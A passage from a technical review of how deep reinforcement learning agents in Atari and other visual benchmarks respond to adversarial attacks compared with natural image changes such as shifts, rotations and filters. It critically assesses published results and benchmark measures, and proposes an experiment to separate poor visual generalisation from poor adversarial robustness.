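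| Change | BankHeist | JamesBond | Pong | River Raid | TimePilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised attack | 0.982 / 0.066 | 0.451 / 0.262 | 0.995 / 0.613 | 0.928 / 0.271 | 0.567 / 0.134 |
| Brightness and contrast | 0.966 / 0.031 | 0.913 / 0.011 | 1.000 / 0.219 | 0.951 / 0.215 | 0.663 / 0.105 |
| Median blur | 0.979 / 0.167 | 0.635 / 0.071 | 1.000 / 0.035 | 0.946 / 0.144 | 0.589 / 0.201 |
| Rotation | 0.997 / 0.052 | 0.635 / 0.028 | 0.990 / 0.102 | 0.942 / 0.042 | 0.581 / 0.102 |
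| Shift | 0.985 / 0.049 | 0.865 / 0.065 | 1.000 / 0.246 | 0.935 / 0.095 | 0.623 / 0.117 |
| Compression artefacts | 0.980 / 0.024 | 0.884 / 0.133 | 0.962 / 0.251 | 0.803 / 0.225 | 0.578 / 0.159 |
| Perspective tilt | 0.998 / 0.040 | 0.865 / 0.012 | 0.996 / 0.014 | 0.968 / 0.042 | 0.624 / 0.044 |

In BankHeist, the agent scored 15 points under the attack, 13 when the picture was shifted by one pixel in each direction, and 2 when it was rotated by 1.4 degrees. Across the five games, the fixed change did more damage than the attack in 24 of 30 comparisons. The two were only loosely matched in perceptual distance, but the mismatch mostly favoured the attack, because the fixed change was perceptually closer to the original frame in 27 of the 30.

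Many of the differences in impact are too small to rank the changes. In TimePilot the impacts lie between 0.57 and 0.66, with standard errors of 0.15 to 0.27. The clearest difference is in JamesBond, where the attack left the agent with 285 points and the fixed changes left it with between 45 and 190. Each result comes from ten runs. If these are ten episodes, as in Korkmaz's related papers, the standard errors do not cover differences between separately trained networks.

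The rotation entry for TimePilot needs some caution because its perceptual distance and standard error are identical to those for Pong, although the angles differ, and its raw score of 3,150 does not fit the stated impact. The brightness setting for River Raid may also remove information from the agent's view. It multiplies every pixel value by 2.4 and subtracts 275. On a scale from 0 to 255, if the software cuts off negative values, every pixel darker than about 115 turns black, so a dark object could disappear altogether.

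### How a fixed change can beat an attack

A rotation chosen without looking at the network does as much harm as an attack computed from the network's weights. By definition, a perfect attacker with the same perceptual limit would do at least as much damage as the rotation. So where a fixed change does more damage than the Carlini-Wagner attack at a smaller perceptual distance, that attack cannot have been the worst one available.

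The attack was designed to change the current action, not to minimise the score over the episode. It also measures the size of its changes in pixels, while Korkmaz compares the results by perceptual distance. In Pong, the attacked frames have a perceptual distance of 0.613, the highest in the table. LPIPS rescales the activations at each position, so a faint pattern on a black background may add a lot to the distance.

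The results show that a tester can find a small, damaging change with very little effort. Korkmaz concludes that such changes are naturally abundant, but that is harder to judge from a single setting per game, particularly since the settings differ between games. A stronger test would, for example, rotate the picture by every angle between −5 and 5 degrees and report the share of angles at which the agent fails.

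In *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) dispute that people fail to notice these fixed changes. They argue that shifts and rotations often visibly alter the picture's layout. They write that newer defences, which use a diffusion model to reconstruct the true frame before the agent acts, can undo many of Korkmaz's changes, and that people can see the rest. Much like the translator for Breakout, these defences repair the picture and can leave the policy unchanged. These defences differ from SA-DQN and RADIAL, the two that Korkmaz tested.

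### Are adversarially trained agents worse at natural changes?

Korkmaz claims that adversarially trained agents are less robust to natural changes than ordinary ones. SA-DQN (which Korkmaz calls SA-DDQN) and RADIAL both penalise a network for decisions that a tiny pixel change could alter. The table gives the normalised impact of the same six fixed changes on agents of each type, at the settings used for the ordinary agents above.

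| Change | BankHeist: ordinary | SA-DDQN | RADIAL | Pong: ordinary | SA-DDQN | RADIAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | 0.971 | 0.881 | 0.959 | 0.996 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Compression artefacts | 0.984 | 0.960 | 1.000 | 0.962 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Perspective tilt | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.996 | 0.992 | 1.000 |
| Median blur | 0.983 | 0.003 | 0.985 | 1.000 | 0.805 | 0.901 |
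| Rotation | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.992 | 0.990 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Shift | 0.989 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

These figures do not support the claim. The adversarially trained agent lost more than the ordinary one in 11 of 24 comparisons, less in 8 and the same in 5. It never lost more by a margin above 0.04, but it sometimes lost much less. Under blur in BankHeist, for example, SA-DDQN kept almost all of its score while the ordinary agent lost 98 per cent.

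The table could hardly have supported the claim, though, because Korkmaz had selected settings at which ordinary agents already fail, and an agent cannot do much worse than one that has lost 98 per cent of its score. The table does show that training against small pixel changes gave almost no protection against shifts, rotations and tilts.

The evidence for the claim comes from sweeps in which Korkmaz varied the strength of four changes (brightness, contrast, rotation and compression). Adding between 3.1 and 20 to every pixel value made the adversarially trained policy collapse, with an impact close to 1, but hardly affected the ordinary policy. The comparison is fair because the ordinary policy has not already failed in this range. The result also fits with the table, where every agent fails on BankHeist under a larger brightness offset of 40 and some extra contrast.

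One might object that these offsets exceed what the agents trained for. SA-DQN is usually trained with a limit of one grey level per pixel, and an offset of 20 is twenty times that. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025) tested such agents at three increasing attack sizes. For SA-DQN in Pong, the share of decisions with a guarantee fell from 100 per cent at the smallest size to zero at the other two. *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2024) likewise found that RADIAL performs well in Atari games under small attacks and fails under large ones.

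The size of a visual change can explain why a defence stops working, but not why a defended agent should do worse than an undefended one. Under optimised attacks beyond the limit, defended agents usually still score higher than undefended ones. RADIAL kept about half of its 46,224 points in RoadRunner at the largest of the three attack sizes, whereas an ordinary DQN agent in other tests scored zero at the smallest.

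A linear example like those in the theory section shows how the sweep's result could arise. Suppose an ordinary network has 7,056 weights, half at +0.01 and half at −0.01, and adversarial training produces a network whose weights are all +0.002. In some state both networks have a score of −0.15, so both correctly stay on the ground. An attack of one grey level per pixel can raise the ordinary network's score by 0.28, which makes it jump, but the other network's by only 0.06. Brightening the whole picture by 3.1 grey levels leaves the ordinary network's score unchanged, because its positive and negative weights cancel. The adversarially trained network's weights are five times smaller but all have the same sign, so the brightening raises its score by 0.17 and makes it jump.

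Real networks may not do this, and one independent result is hard to reconcile with the sweep. *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (2022) reports that SA-DQN and RADIAL withstand PGD at a limit of 3/255. An attacker with that limit could brighten the whole picture by three grey levels. If PGD found the worst change allowed, this brightening could not have hurt those agents more than PGD did, so a collapse at 3.1 would be surprising.

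PGD may have missed the worst change, since the same paper found both defences vulnerable to a stronger attack. The agents may also have received different input. According to *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021), the agents released with SA-DQN and RADIAL act on a single frame, while the traditional Atari set-up stacks four. If Korkmaz's ordinary agents received four frames and the others one, part of the difference could come from the input rather than the training. Running the brightness sweep on the released agents and on ordinary agents with identical input would check the claim with little effort.

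### The explanation by spatial frequency

Korkmaz explains the results by spatial frequency. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, with low frequencies for broad, smooth variations in brightness and high frequencies for edges and fine texture. If $F(u,v)$ is the strength of the pattern with $u$ waves in one direction and $v$ in the other, the energy at frequency $f$ is

$$E(f)=\sum_{\max(u,v)=f}|F(u,v)|^2$$

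In River Raid, the optimised attack increased energy at high frequencies, compression reduced it there, and changes in brightness and perspective reduced it at low frequencies. On this account, adversarial training protects an agent against fine-grained changes but makes it more vulnerable to changes in another part of the spectrum.

The idea goes back to *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies* (Korkmaz, 2021), which computed the smallest Carlini-Wagner attacks on ordinary and adversarially trained (SA-DDQN) agents in RoadRunner, BankHeist and Freeway. The attacks on the adversarially trained agents had more of their energy at low frequencies.

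This is good evidence that the agent's weakest point has moved, but it does not show that the agent has become more vulnerable to smooth (low-frequency) changes. Suppose an ordinary agent fails under a fine-grained change of size 1 or a smooth change of size 3, and adversarial training raises these thresholds to 10 and 5. The smallest successful attack is now smooth instead of fine-grained, but the agent resists both kinds better than before.

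The account does explain two of the results. A uniform change in brightness affects only the lowest frequency, zero, where the sweep found adversarially trained agents to be worse. Blur removes fine detail, and SA-DDQN was immune to it in BankHeist. But RADIAL, which is also a form of adversarial training, lost 98.5 per cent of its score under the same blur. Neither method gave useful protection against compression artefacts, which are another high-frequency change. The account also predicts that the adversarially trained agents should do worse at the fixed brightness setting in BankHeist, but they did slightly better.

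A shift presents a different difficulty. Moving an image sideways changes the position of its wave patterns and not their strength, so $E(f)$ stays the same apart from effects at the edge of the picture. The energy spectrum therefore cannot show why a shift is harmful. An alternative is to look at the difference between the shifted image and the original. For a one-pixel shift of an 84-pixel image, a pattern with $k$ waves across the picture appears in that difference with its strength multiplied by

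$$2\sin\!\Big(\frac{\pi k}{84}\Big)$$

which is about 0.07 for one wave and 2 for the finest pattern of 42 waves. By this measure a small shift is mostly a high-frequency change, and adversarial training ought to help. In both games, SA-DDQN and RADIAL lost everything. The likeliest reason is size, since a shift can change pixels at an edge by more than a hundred grey levels.

Korkmaz's other measurements do not point clearly to low frequencies either. In the 2021 paper, Korkmaz set each pixel to black in turn and recorded how much worse the network rated the action it then preferred. Squaring the published measure of spread gives a rough count of the pixels that matter. In Pong, the count is about 2,500 for the ordinary agent and 4 for the adversarially trained one. In BankHeist, the counts are about 1,500 and 24. A single-pixel change contains all frequencies equally, so a weakness concentrated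 in a few pixels is not a low-frequency weakness.

*Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Korkmaz, 2024) collected the network's gradients in every state over ten episodes and extracted the single direction that best summarises them. For adversarially trained agents, that direction was spread more evenly across frequencies. In RoadRunner and Freeway, these agents' sensitivity also varied more from state to state, which could matter in games where one bad decision is fatal.

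The 2024 paper also compares how attacks and fixed changes alter this direction. A score near 1 means that the old direction still captures most of the network's sensitivity. In Freeway, the score was 0.99 for a second set of unaltered frames, between 0.69 and 0.95 under four attacks, and 0.14 under rotation. Korkmaz interprets this as evidence that fixed changes expose different weaknesses from attacks. A simpler explanation is possible for rotations and tilts, because the method compares directions pixel by pixel. If the picture moves, the sensitive pixels move with it, even when the network is sensitive to the same objects as before. Changes in brightness and compression do not move the picture, and in Freeway they scored 0.87 and 0.91, within the range of the attacks.

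### One pattern added to every frame

Korkmaz (2022), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features across MDPs*, separates the effect of a change's size from the effect of its direction. Korkmaz computed an attack on a single frame, scaled it to a set Euclidean size and added the same pattern to every frame of another episode. The control was random Gaussian noise of equal size. Korkmaz set the size low enough for the noise to be nearly harmless, with an impact between 0.03 and 0.08 in six games. The single pattern had an impact between 0.52 and 1 with one of the two attack methods, a variant that alters fewer pixels.

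In JamesBond, that one pattern did far more damage than a new attack on every frame, with an impact of 0.61 compared with 0.10. The repeated pattern kept pushing the agent towards the same action, and it could no longer jump far enough to clear obstacles. The new attacks caused a different mistake each time, and most of those mistakes did little harm. This may also be why the frame-by-frame attack in the 2023 study did relatively badly in JamesBond.

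Patterns computed on an ordinary agent also harmed SA-DDQN agents in the same game. Their impact was 0.40 in RoadRunner, 0.76 in BankHeist and 1 in Pong, while the impact of noise of the same size never exceeded 0.06. The patterns were computed without using the SA-DDQN network, so they are fixed changes for the SA-DDQN agents, although they were optimised for the ordinary agent. The certificates may still hold, because a limit on Euclidean size allows single pixels to change by more than 1/255.

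The 2022 paper concludes that the two kinds of agent share sensitive directions, while the 2024 paper concludes that adversarial training changes which directions are sensitive. Both can be true, because a pattern may harm an agent without being the one it is most sensitive to.

In the 2021 paper, Korkmaz claims to have overcome SA-DDQN's certified defence with changes below 1/255. A valid certificate proves that changes this small cannot alter the agent's decision on a given frame, so the successful attacks must have hit frames without a certificate, or agents with a smaller share of certified frames than those Zhang and colleagues tested.

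### Adversarial methods aimed at generalisation

In the Procgen games, Oikarinen and colleagues found that RADIAL's resistance to attacks carries over to unseen levels, where their agents still earned high rewards under PGD attacks at 5/255. This independent result is more favourable to adversarial training than Korkmaz's results, which might suggest that such training is at odds with generalisation. Oikarinen and colleagues also write that RADIAL could extend to rotations or changes of colour and brightness, but it would need bounds on the network's output under those changes.

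A 2025 method uses the word "adversarial" for something else. Xie and Zhang (2025), in *A Dual-Agent Adversarial Framework for Robust Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, train two agents side by side. Each has its own encoder $\psi$ and a policy $\pi$ that acts on the encoder's output. For an image $s$ from its own experience, agent 1 adds the following term to its ordinary loss:

$$D\big[\pi_1(\psi_1(s)),\,\pi_1(\psi_2(s))\big]-D\big[\pi_2(\psi_2(s)),\,\pi_2(\psi_1(s))\big]$$

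where $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far two sets of action probabilities differ. Minimising the first part trains agent 1 to act in the same way whichever encoder processed the image. Minimising the whole term also trains the encoders to disturb agent 2's decisions. Agent 2 does the same in return. The hope is that both policies will come to depend only on what matters in the game.

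Xie and Zhang trained agents on 500 hard levels of each of eight Procgen games for 50 million steps and tested them on the full range of levels. Plain PPO averaged 2.87 across the games, and the two adversarial agents averaged 5.45 and 5.51. About 70 per cent of the improvement comes from two games, BigFish and FruitBot, in which plain PPO barely scored. Scores rose in four other games, stayed level in Dodgeball and fell slightly in CaveFlyer.

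These numbers come from three random seeds and are averaged over all of training, so a method that learns faster scores higher even if its final performance is no better. Xie and Zhang report that training performance also improved, so the higher test scores need not reflect a smaller generalisation gap. Procgen levels differ in layout as well as appearance.

Their theoretical argument does not add much support. They prove that performance over all levels is at least

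$$\eta-\frac{2r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}(1-M)$$

where $\eta$ is performance on the training levels, $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward and $M$ is the probability that a random level is one of the training levels. With their $\gamma$ of 0.999, and $M$ close to zero for 500 levels out of a vast number, the guarantee is $\eta$ minus about 2,000 times the largest reward. No return can exceed 1,000 times that reward or fall below minus 1,000 times it, so the bound excludes almost nothing.

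Rahman and Xue (2023), in *Adversarial Style Transfer for Robust Policy Optimization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, also report better test scores on many Procgen games than PPO and RAD, a data augmentation method. Their policy learns to act well even when an adversarial network redraws the image in a different style.

So adversarial training can accompany better generalisation, but these two methods are weak evidence about SA-DQN or RADIAL. Their adversaries change the style or the internal representation. Such changes resemble the differences between old and new levels more than a change of one grey level per pixel does. Xie and Zhang's main results contain no pixel attack, so they do not show whether an agent that generalises better also resists attacks better.

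### Unfamiliar opponents and optimised ones

If an attack succeeds, the agent may have failed simply because the input was unfamiliar. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) includes a direct control for this. Its agents control simulated robots in two-player games, such as one in which a runner tries to get past a blocker. Each agent receives the positions, velocities and contact forces of its own joints, and the positions of its opponent's joints, as numbers rather than pixels. The attacker can influence these numbers only by moving the opponent's body.

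The agents under attack had trained for at least 680 million steps against earlier versions of their opponents. Gleave and colleagues then trained new opponents for 20 million steps to beat them. In the running game, the new blocker fell to the ground in a contorted position and did not stand up, yet the runner lost 86 per cent of episodes against it, compared with 47 per cent against a normal blocker.

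Two control opponents, one that moved at random and one that applied no force, won less than 1 per cent of episodes in the running game and in sumo wrestling, although both behaved very differently from anything the agents met in training. The blocker's movements therefore had to suit the weaknesses of that particular runner, since strange behaviour alone was not enough to make the runner fail.

Gleave and colleagues also fixed the opponent's reported position so that the runner could not see it. The runner then won 99 per cent of episodes against the contorted blocker, so the blocker had been winning by changing what the runner observed, not by getting in its way. Against a normal blocker, the same change raised the runner's losses from 47 to 78 per cent.

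The control is less clear in a penalty shoot-out, where the random and motionless opponents won 30 to 50 per cent of episodes. A missed shot counts as a win for the goalkeeper even if the goalkeeper does nothing, so some of those wins may not come from confusing the kicker. Gleave and colleagues also tested only two kinds of odd behaviour, a small sample from which to conclude that most of their agents are robust to unfamiliar input in general.

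The result contrasts with the Atari experiments, in which changes that nobody had optimised made most agents fail. One plausible reason is that the robot agents had trained against many versions of their opponents, while each Atari agent had trained on one game with one appearance. The type of input may also matter.

### A test that separates the two weaknesses

None of these studies varies both the training method and the type of visual change enough to separate poor visual generalisation from poor adversarial robustness. Korkmaz's comparisons come closest, but they include no agents trained with data augmentation. A cleaner experiment would train three kinds of agent on the same game: ordinary agents, agents trained on randomly cropped or recoloured frames, and agents given adversarial training such as RADIAL. All would need the same network architecture, number of stacked frames and amount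 of experience, with at least five separately trained networks of each kind. Each network would then play under four conditions.

The first is the clean game, which provides the score that the agent can lose.

To make random noise of matched size, the tester moves each pixel up or down by exactly $\varepsilon$ with equal probability, and draws the directions again for every frame. Under either pixel norm, this noise is as large as an attack that changes every pixel by the full limit. It also barely changes the average brightness, unlike the noise that Kos and Song used in Pong.

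For the fixed changes, the tester chooses a complete grid of settings in advance, for example every shift of up to two pixels in each direction and every brightness offset from −20 to 20. Reporting results for the whole grid avoids relying on settings that suit one type of agent. Training a new agent on the altered picture should confirm that the game is still playable.

The attack has to be adapted to each network, because a poorly suited attack would make the agent look more robust than it is. *Breaking the Barrier* (2024), for instance, tests agents that average their decisions over noisy copies of the image, and uses attacks strengthened to work against this averaging. The attack must also leave the information the agent needs in the image. An attack described by Sun and colleagues fails this condition because it erases a pedestrian from a car's camera image.

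Losses in the last three conditions, as shares of the clean score, would then point to different weaknesses.

| Random noise | Fixed changes | Adapted attack | What the pattern indicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | Large | Poor adversarial robustness only |
| Small | Large | Small | Poor visual generalisation only |
| Small | Large | Large | Both weaknesses |
| Large | Any | Large | Sensitivity to almost any disturbance of that size |
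| Small | Small | Small | Neither weakness within the tested limits |

Existing results fill in some of these rows, though they come from different papers and probably from different networks. The runner in the robot game matches the first row, with the odd opponents in place of fixed changes. SA-DQN in Pong matches the second, since it lost about 2 per cent of its score under noise, none under PGD at 1/255 and all of it under a small shift. The ordinary Pong agent matches the third, losing about 5 per cent under noise and nearly 100 per cent under both the shift and the attack.

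The fixed changes and the attack still differ in size as well as in how the tester picks them. An extra condition removes the size difference by letting an attacker choose the most damaging shift from the same grid at every frame. The average over the grid then measures generalisation and the attacker's result measures the worst case, both on the same set of pictures. If an agent copes with every constant shift but fails when an attacker varies the shift from frame to frame, its weakness is adversarial.

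Comparing the three kinds of agent would show whether the weaknesses have a common cause. If augmentation reduced only the losses from fixed changes and adversarial training reduced only those from attacks, the two weaknesses would probably need separate remedies. If either kind of training reduced both types of loss, that would suggest a shared cause, provided the agent still scored as well in the clean game.

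## Benchmarks of visual change: what they vary and what they measure

A researcher who picks fixed visual changes for a single experiment may pick ones that suit a particular type of agent. A benchmark reduces this risk because everyone who uses it trains and tests on the same published settings. What can be learned about vision from a benchmark score still depends on what else changes between training and test and how the score is calculated.

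*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced Procgen, a set of 16 games with procedurally generated levels. A number called the seed determines everything about a level. Agents usually train on 500 seeds, or 200 in an easier version, and then play levels drawn from the full range of seeds.

Two other benchmarks build on the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of simulated physics tasks such as making a two-legged body walk. *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning by Soft Data Augmentation* (Hansen and Wang, 2020) introduced the DMControl Generalization Benchmark, in which agents train in one fixed environment and then face random colours or video backgrounds. *The Distracting Control Suite* (Stone, Ramirez and colleagues, 2021) added camera movement and put every type of change on a scale from 0 to 1.

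*RL-ViGen* (Yuan, Yang and colleagues, 2023) covers a wider range of tasks: locomotion, table-top robot arms, a dexterous hand, indoor navigation and driving. KAGE-Bench uses Cherepanov and colleagues' platform game and has only one task, but it allows much finer control over the picture.

| Benchmark | What changes between training and test | Do layout or dynamics change? | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
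| Procgen | The seed, which sets layout, objects, backgrounds and timing | Layout always, and game constants in some games | Return, rescaled so that a policy that cannot see scores about 0 |
| DMControl Generalization Benchmark | Colours or video backgrounds, each in an easy and a hard version | No | Return |
| Distracting Control Suite | Camera, colours and background, separately or together | No | Return after 500,000 steps |
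| RL-ViGen | Appearance, lighting, camera, scene structure or the robot's body | Yes, in the tests of scene structure and robot body | Return or success rate |
| KAGE-Bench | One aspect of the rendering | No | Distance, progress, success rate and return |

### Why a gap on Procgen is not purely visual

In Procgen's Maze, a mouse has to find a piece of cheese, and a new seed changes both the maze and the artwork. An agent that recognises each training maze and repeats a memorised route will fail in a new one, however well it copes with unfamiliar colours. In BossFight, the seed also sets the enemy's health and the number of rounds.

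Let $J(L,V)$ be an agent's average return with layouts $L$ and visual appearance $V$. The generalisation gap is then the sum of two losses:

$$J(L,V)-J(L',V')=\big[J(L,V)-J(L,V')\big]+\big[J(L,V')-J(L',V')\big]$$

where $L'$ and $V'$ are the new layouts and appearance. The first bracket is the loss from new appearance and the second the loss from new layouts. Separating them requires $J(L,V')$, the return on old layouts with new artwork. The standard benchmark cannot provide it, because one seed sets both. A gap of 10 points could be entirely visual, entirely due to layout, or any mixture.

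The gap reflects a failure to generalise. Harder test levels are unlikely to explain it, because the 500 training levels are in effect a random sample from the full range, so both sets should be about equally difficult on average. Cobbe and colleagues found that the agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels to close the gap. In another experiment, agents trained on levels in a fixed order became competent at the first several, but when the order was random, they showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general. Neither result shows whether the agents had memorised pictures or routes.

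Kirk and colleagues argue that benchmarks built purely on generated levels limit the precision of research. They recommend combining generated levels with factors researchers can control.

### Changes on a scale, and changes in combination

The Distracting Control Suite does not change the physics, and its scales can be used to find the point at which an agent starts to fail. Stone and colleagues trained agents without distractions, then tested them on one type of change at a time. The best agents lost half their score at 0.6 on the colour scale, where each colour channel may shift by up to 60 per cent of its range. They also lost half at 0.2 on the camera scale, where the camera may swing by up to 18 degrees and its distance may vary from 0.9 to 1.3 times the usual.

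Background changes reduced performance the most. When the researchers blended a video frame into the original background, the best agents lost half their score before the new image reached a weight of 0.1. At that weight, no pixel can change by more than about 25 grey levels out of 255. Testing only fully replaced backgrounds would have revealed the failure, but not how little of the new image was enough to cause it.

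Combining changes lowered scores more than their separate effects would suggest. One of the better methods kept 52 per cent of its clean score with moderate camera movement, 91 per cent with moving colours and 83 per cent with moving backgrounds. If these effects multiplied, the agent would have kept 39 per cent with all three, but it kept only 13 per cent. Tests that vary one thing at a time can therefore underestimate how badly an agent will do when several things change at once.

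These combined scores do not measure a generalisation gap, because the agents also trained with the distractions. A low score may mean that an agent never learned the task. To find out how low a score could go, Stone and colleagues turned the camera backwards so that the agent could not see anything relevant. With all three distractions moving at the moderate setting, agents with the normal camera view scored barely higher than this one.

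The DMControl Generalization Benchmark keeps the training environment fixed. On the walking task, agents trained with random crops scored 636 under mild colour changes and 400 under strong ones. They scored 606 when a video replaced only the sky, but 56 when it replaced the floor too. Hansen and Wang suspect observational overfitting, the reliance on irrelevant cues that Song and colleagues described. But the floor may help an agent judge its height or speed, in which case some of the loss would come from missing information.

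RL-ViGen contains both visual and non-visual tests. Changing the weather in the driving task mainly alters the picture, while replacing one robot arm with another alters the machine the policy controls. In the test of scene structure, agents trained on highways had to drive through tunnels, narrow roads and roundabouts in heavy rain at sunset. All eight methods did poorly, but the test changed the weather and the roads together, so the poor performance cannot be attributed to either one alone. Yuan and colleagues also found that no method was best across the benchmark. One did best at indoor navigation, another at driving, and a third under large camera changes.

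### KAGE-Bench: one visual change at a time

KAGE-Bench consists of 34 pairs of settings, each with one rendering for training and another for testing. In all but one pair, the two renderings differ in a single respect, such as the background or the strength of an image filter. The remaining pair changes both the shape and the colour of the figure. For each pair, Cherepanov and colleagues trained ten agents for 25 million steps each. The table gives the averages for the six groups of pairs.

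| What changes | Pairs | Success in training | Success in test | Success lost (%) | Distance lost (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure's appearance | 5 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 21.1 | 2.4 |
| Background | 10 | 0.90 | 0.42 | 53.3 | 30.5 |
| Extra characters or shapes | 6 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 30.9 | 4.0 |
| Lighting effects | 3 | 0.82 | 0.16 | 80.5 | 20.8 |
| Image filters | 9 | 0.83 | 0.11 | 86.8 | 11.7 |
| Colour of the platforms | 1 | 0.86 | 0.32 | 62.8 | 4.0 |

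Cherepanov and colleagues caution that this order of visual changes is specific to their game and standard agent. The group averages can also hide large differences between pairs, most clearly for backgrounds.

| Training background | Test background | Success in training | Success in test | Success lost (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Noise | 0.90 | 0.01 | 98.9 |
| Black | Purple, lime or indigo | 0.90 | 0.01 | 98.9 |
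| Red, green or blue | Purple, lime or indigo | 0.80 | 0.65 | 18.8 |
| Black | 128 images | 0.90 | 0.06 | 93.3 |
| One image | Another image | 0.94 | 0.85 | 9.6 |
| Three images | Another image | 0.77 | 0.78 | none |

In five of the ten background pairs, the agents trained only on a black background, and their test success averages about 0.03. In the other five, it averages about 0.83. The group average of 0.42 is close to neither and depends on the benchmark's mix of pairs.

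Two of the pairs share the test colours purple, lime and indigo. Agents trained on black lost nearly all their success, while those trained on three other colours lost less than a fifth. The loss therefore depends on the training backgrounds, not just on how difficult the new ones are.

Training on a single image made agents much less fragile, at least on the one new image tested. This fits the explanation that training on black leaves some weights unconstrained, since an image that scrolls as the figure runs gives each pixel many different values. But nobody examined the weights or tested the agents trained on images with noise or plain purple.

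Some of the training scores are low because whole runs failed. The results repeatedly show a success rate of 0.90 with a standard error of 0.10, which is what nine perfect runs and one complete failure would produce. Training success ranges from 0.60 to 1.00 across the nine filter pairs, even though all of them use unfiltered images in training. The pair with three training images scored only 0.77 in training, but a second version with a skeleton as the figure scored 0.97 in training and 0.98 in test.

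Relative loss is a better measure than the plain difference when runs fail in this way. Suppose that a share $q$ of the runs learn the game perfectly and succeed at a rate $s$ under the new picture, while the rest fail everywhere. The difference in success is $q(1-s)$, which depends on how many runs failed, while the relative loss is

$$\frac{q-qs}{q}=1-s$$

For example, removing all colour reduced success from 1.00 to 0.02, and adding a bright light in the centre of the picture reduced success from 0.60 to 0.01. The absolute drops are 0.98 and 0.59, but both relative drops are about 98 per cent.

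### How the measure changes the verdict

The filters prevented most of the agents' successes but only slightly reduced the distance they covered, because a success requires at least 490 units. Every episode lasts 500 steps, whatever mistakes the agent makes, and the best runs gain about one unit per step. An agent that loses more than about ten steps, perhaps by getting stuck at a ledge, therefore falls short. Without colour, agents still covered 436 units on average, 89 per cent of the distance they needed.

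Under another filter, which randomly shifts the colours at every step, success fell from 0.80 to 0.07, while distance rose slightly, from 407 to 421 units. Measuring distance alone would therefore miss the harm this filter does.

Success rate is not a reliable measure of skill either. The policy that ignores the picture and always moves right and jumps succeeds in 59 per cent of runs. Under the test rendering, the trained agents succeeded less often than that in 25 of the 34 pairs, and much less often against a noise background. Yet their returns were far better, with a worst test average of about −1,979, compared with about −5,000 for the blind policy.

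A similar problem may have affected RL-ViGen's driving results. One method, DrQ, generalised better than expected to new weather. Yuan and colleagues suspect that its policy had collapsed and produced much the same actions whatever the image, which would explain its stable performance.

Cobbe and colleagues set the bottom of Procgen's scoring scale by training a policy with the images masked out. In the hard version of CoinRun, this blind policy earns 5 of a possible 10 points, so a raw score of 5 is no evidence that an agent gets anything useful from the images.

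### How the checkpoint changes the gap

An agent's ability to cope with a new picture can rise and fall during training, so the gap also depends on which checkpoint (saved version of the agent) researchers test. Cherepanov and colleagues evaluated their agents every 300 rounds of training, or about five times per run at their batch size. Each evaluation used 128 episodes of each rendering, and they kept the highest value of each measure for each rendering.

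Let $T_k$ and $E_k$ be the training and test scores at checkpoint $k$, and let $k^*$ be the checkpoint with the best training score. Then

$$\max_k T_k-\max_k E_k\;\le\;T_{k^*}-E_{k^*}$$

because the test score at $k^*$ cannot exceed the best test score. The published gap is therefore never larger than the gap for a user who picks the checkpoint by its training score. Suppose that training success at three checkpoints is 0.90, 0.95 and 1.00, and test success is 0.2, 0.6 and 0.3. The method of Cherepanov and colleagues gives a gap of 0.4, but the user picks the last checkpoint and gets a gap of 0.7.

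They chose this method to find out how well an agent could transfer in principle. It gives an upper limit on transfer for the checkpoints they evaluated, which makes the collapses more convincing. With black in training and noise in the test, even the best checkpoints averaged only 0.01. The small gaps are less convincing, because a user without access to the test rendering could not know which checkpoint to keep. Chance also inflates the scores. If the true success rate is 0.5, the best of five evaluations of 128 episodes each will be about 0.05 too high on average.

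### How large the changes are

Most of the filters in KAGE-Bench are far stronger than a change of one grey level per pixel. The random noise has a standard deviation of 100 on a scale from 0 to 255. Brightness, contrast and hue are each set to the end of the range the researchers display. The filter that darkens the picture's edges has a strength of 10, although a comment in the configuration file gives its expected range as roughly 0 to 1.

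Some of these filters may hide information that any player would need. The contrast filter multiplies each pixel's distance from mid-grey by 128, so a value one level above mid-grey becomes white. Two objects in different light shades could look identical. Cherepanov and colleagues did not report training new agents on the filtered images, which would have shown whether the game was still playable. The test that adds seven shapes identical to the figure raises the same doubt. Success fell from 0.75 to 0.06, but the agents act on single frames, and a person might also struggle to pick out the right shape from a still picture.

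Removing the colour is a fairer test because the platforms remain just as visible against the black background. The platforms are cyan in the training game and should turn white without saturation, which changes the red channel by up to 255 levels. This would hardly trouble a person, but the agents' success fell by 98 per cent.

KAGE-Bench does not include small geometric changes, such as the one-pixel shift that ruined the Atari agents' performance in Korkmaz's tests. Cherepanov and colleagues list geometric changes as future work. Their software allows most filters to vary gradually, and they publish curves for increasing numbers of distracting shapes and strengths of a central light.

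Their curve for background colours looks similar but does not show increasing severity. Each point adds one more colour to a mixture that always includes the black used in training. An agent that succeeded every time on black, and only on black, would score 0.5 with two colours, 0.33 with three and 0.2 with five, so the curve would slope gently downwards even though the agent failed on every new colour.

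### Why a high score is no evidence of resistance to attack

A benchmark of fixed changes can show that a policy fails under a particular rendering. If nothing else changed, it can also show that the rendering caused the failure. If two training methods are tested on the same renderings, it can show which performs better on average. However, an agent's average performance over a set of images does not determine its worst-case performance.

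If an agent succeeds in all 128 test episodes, its true failure rate under the same distribution of renderings is probably below 2.3 per cent, the upper end of a 95 per cent confidence interval. An attacker does not draw from that distribution and may find a weakness that none of the test pictures reveals, as with the linear network that does not react to uniform brightening.

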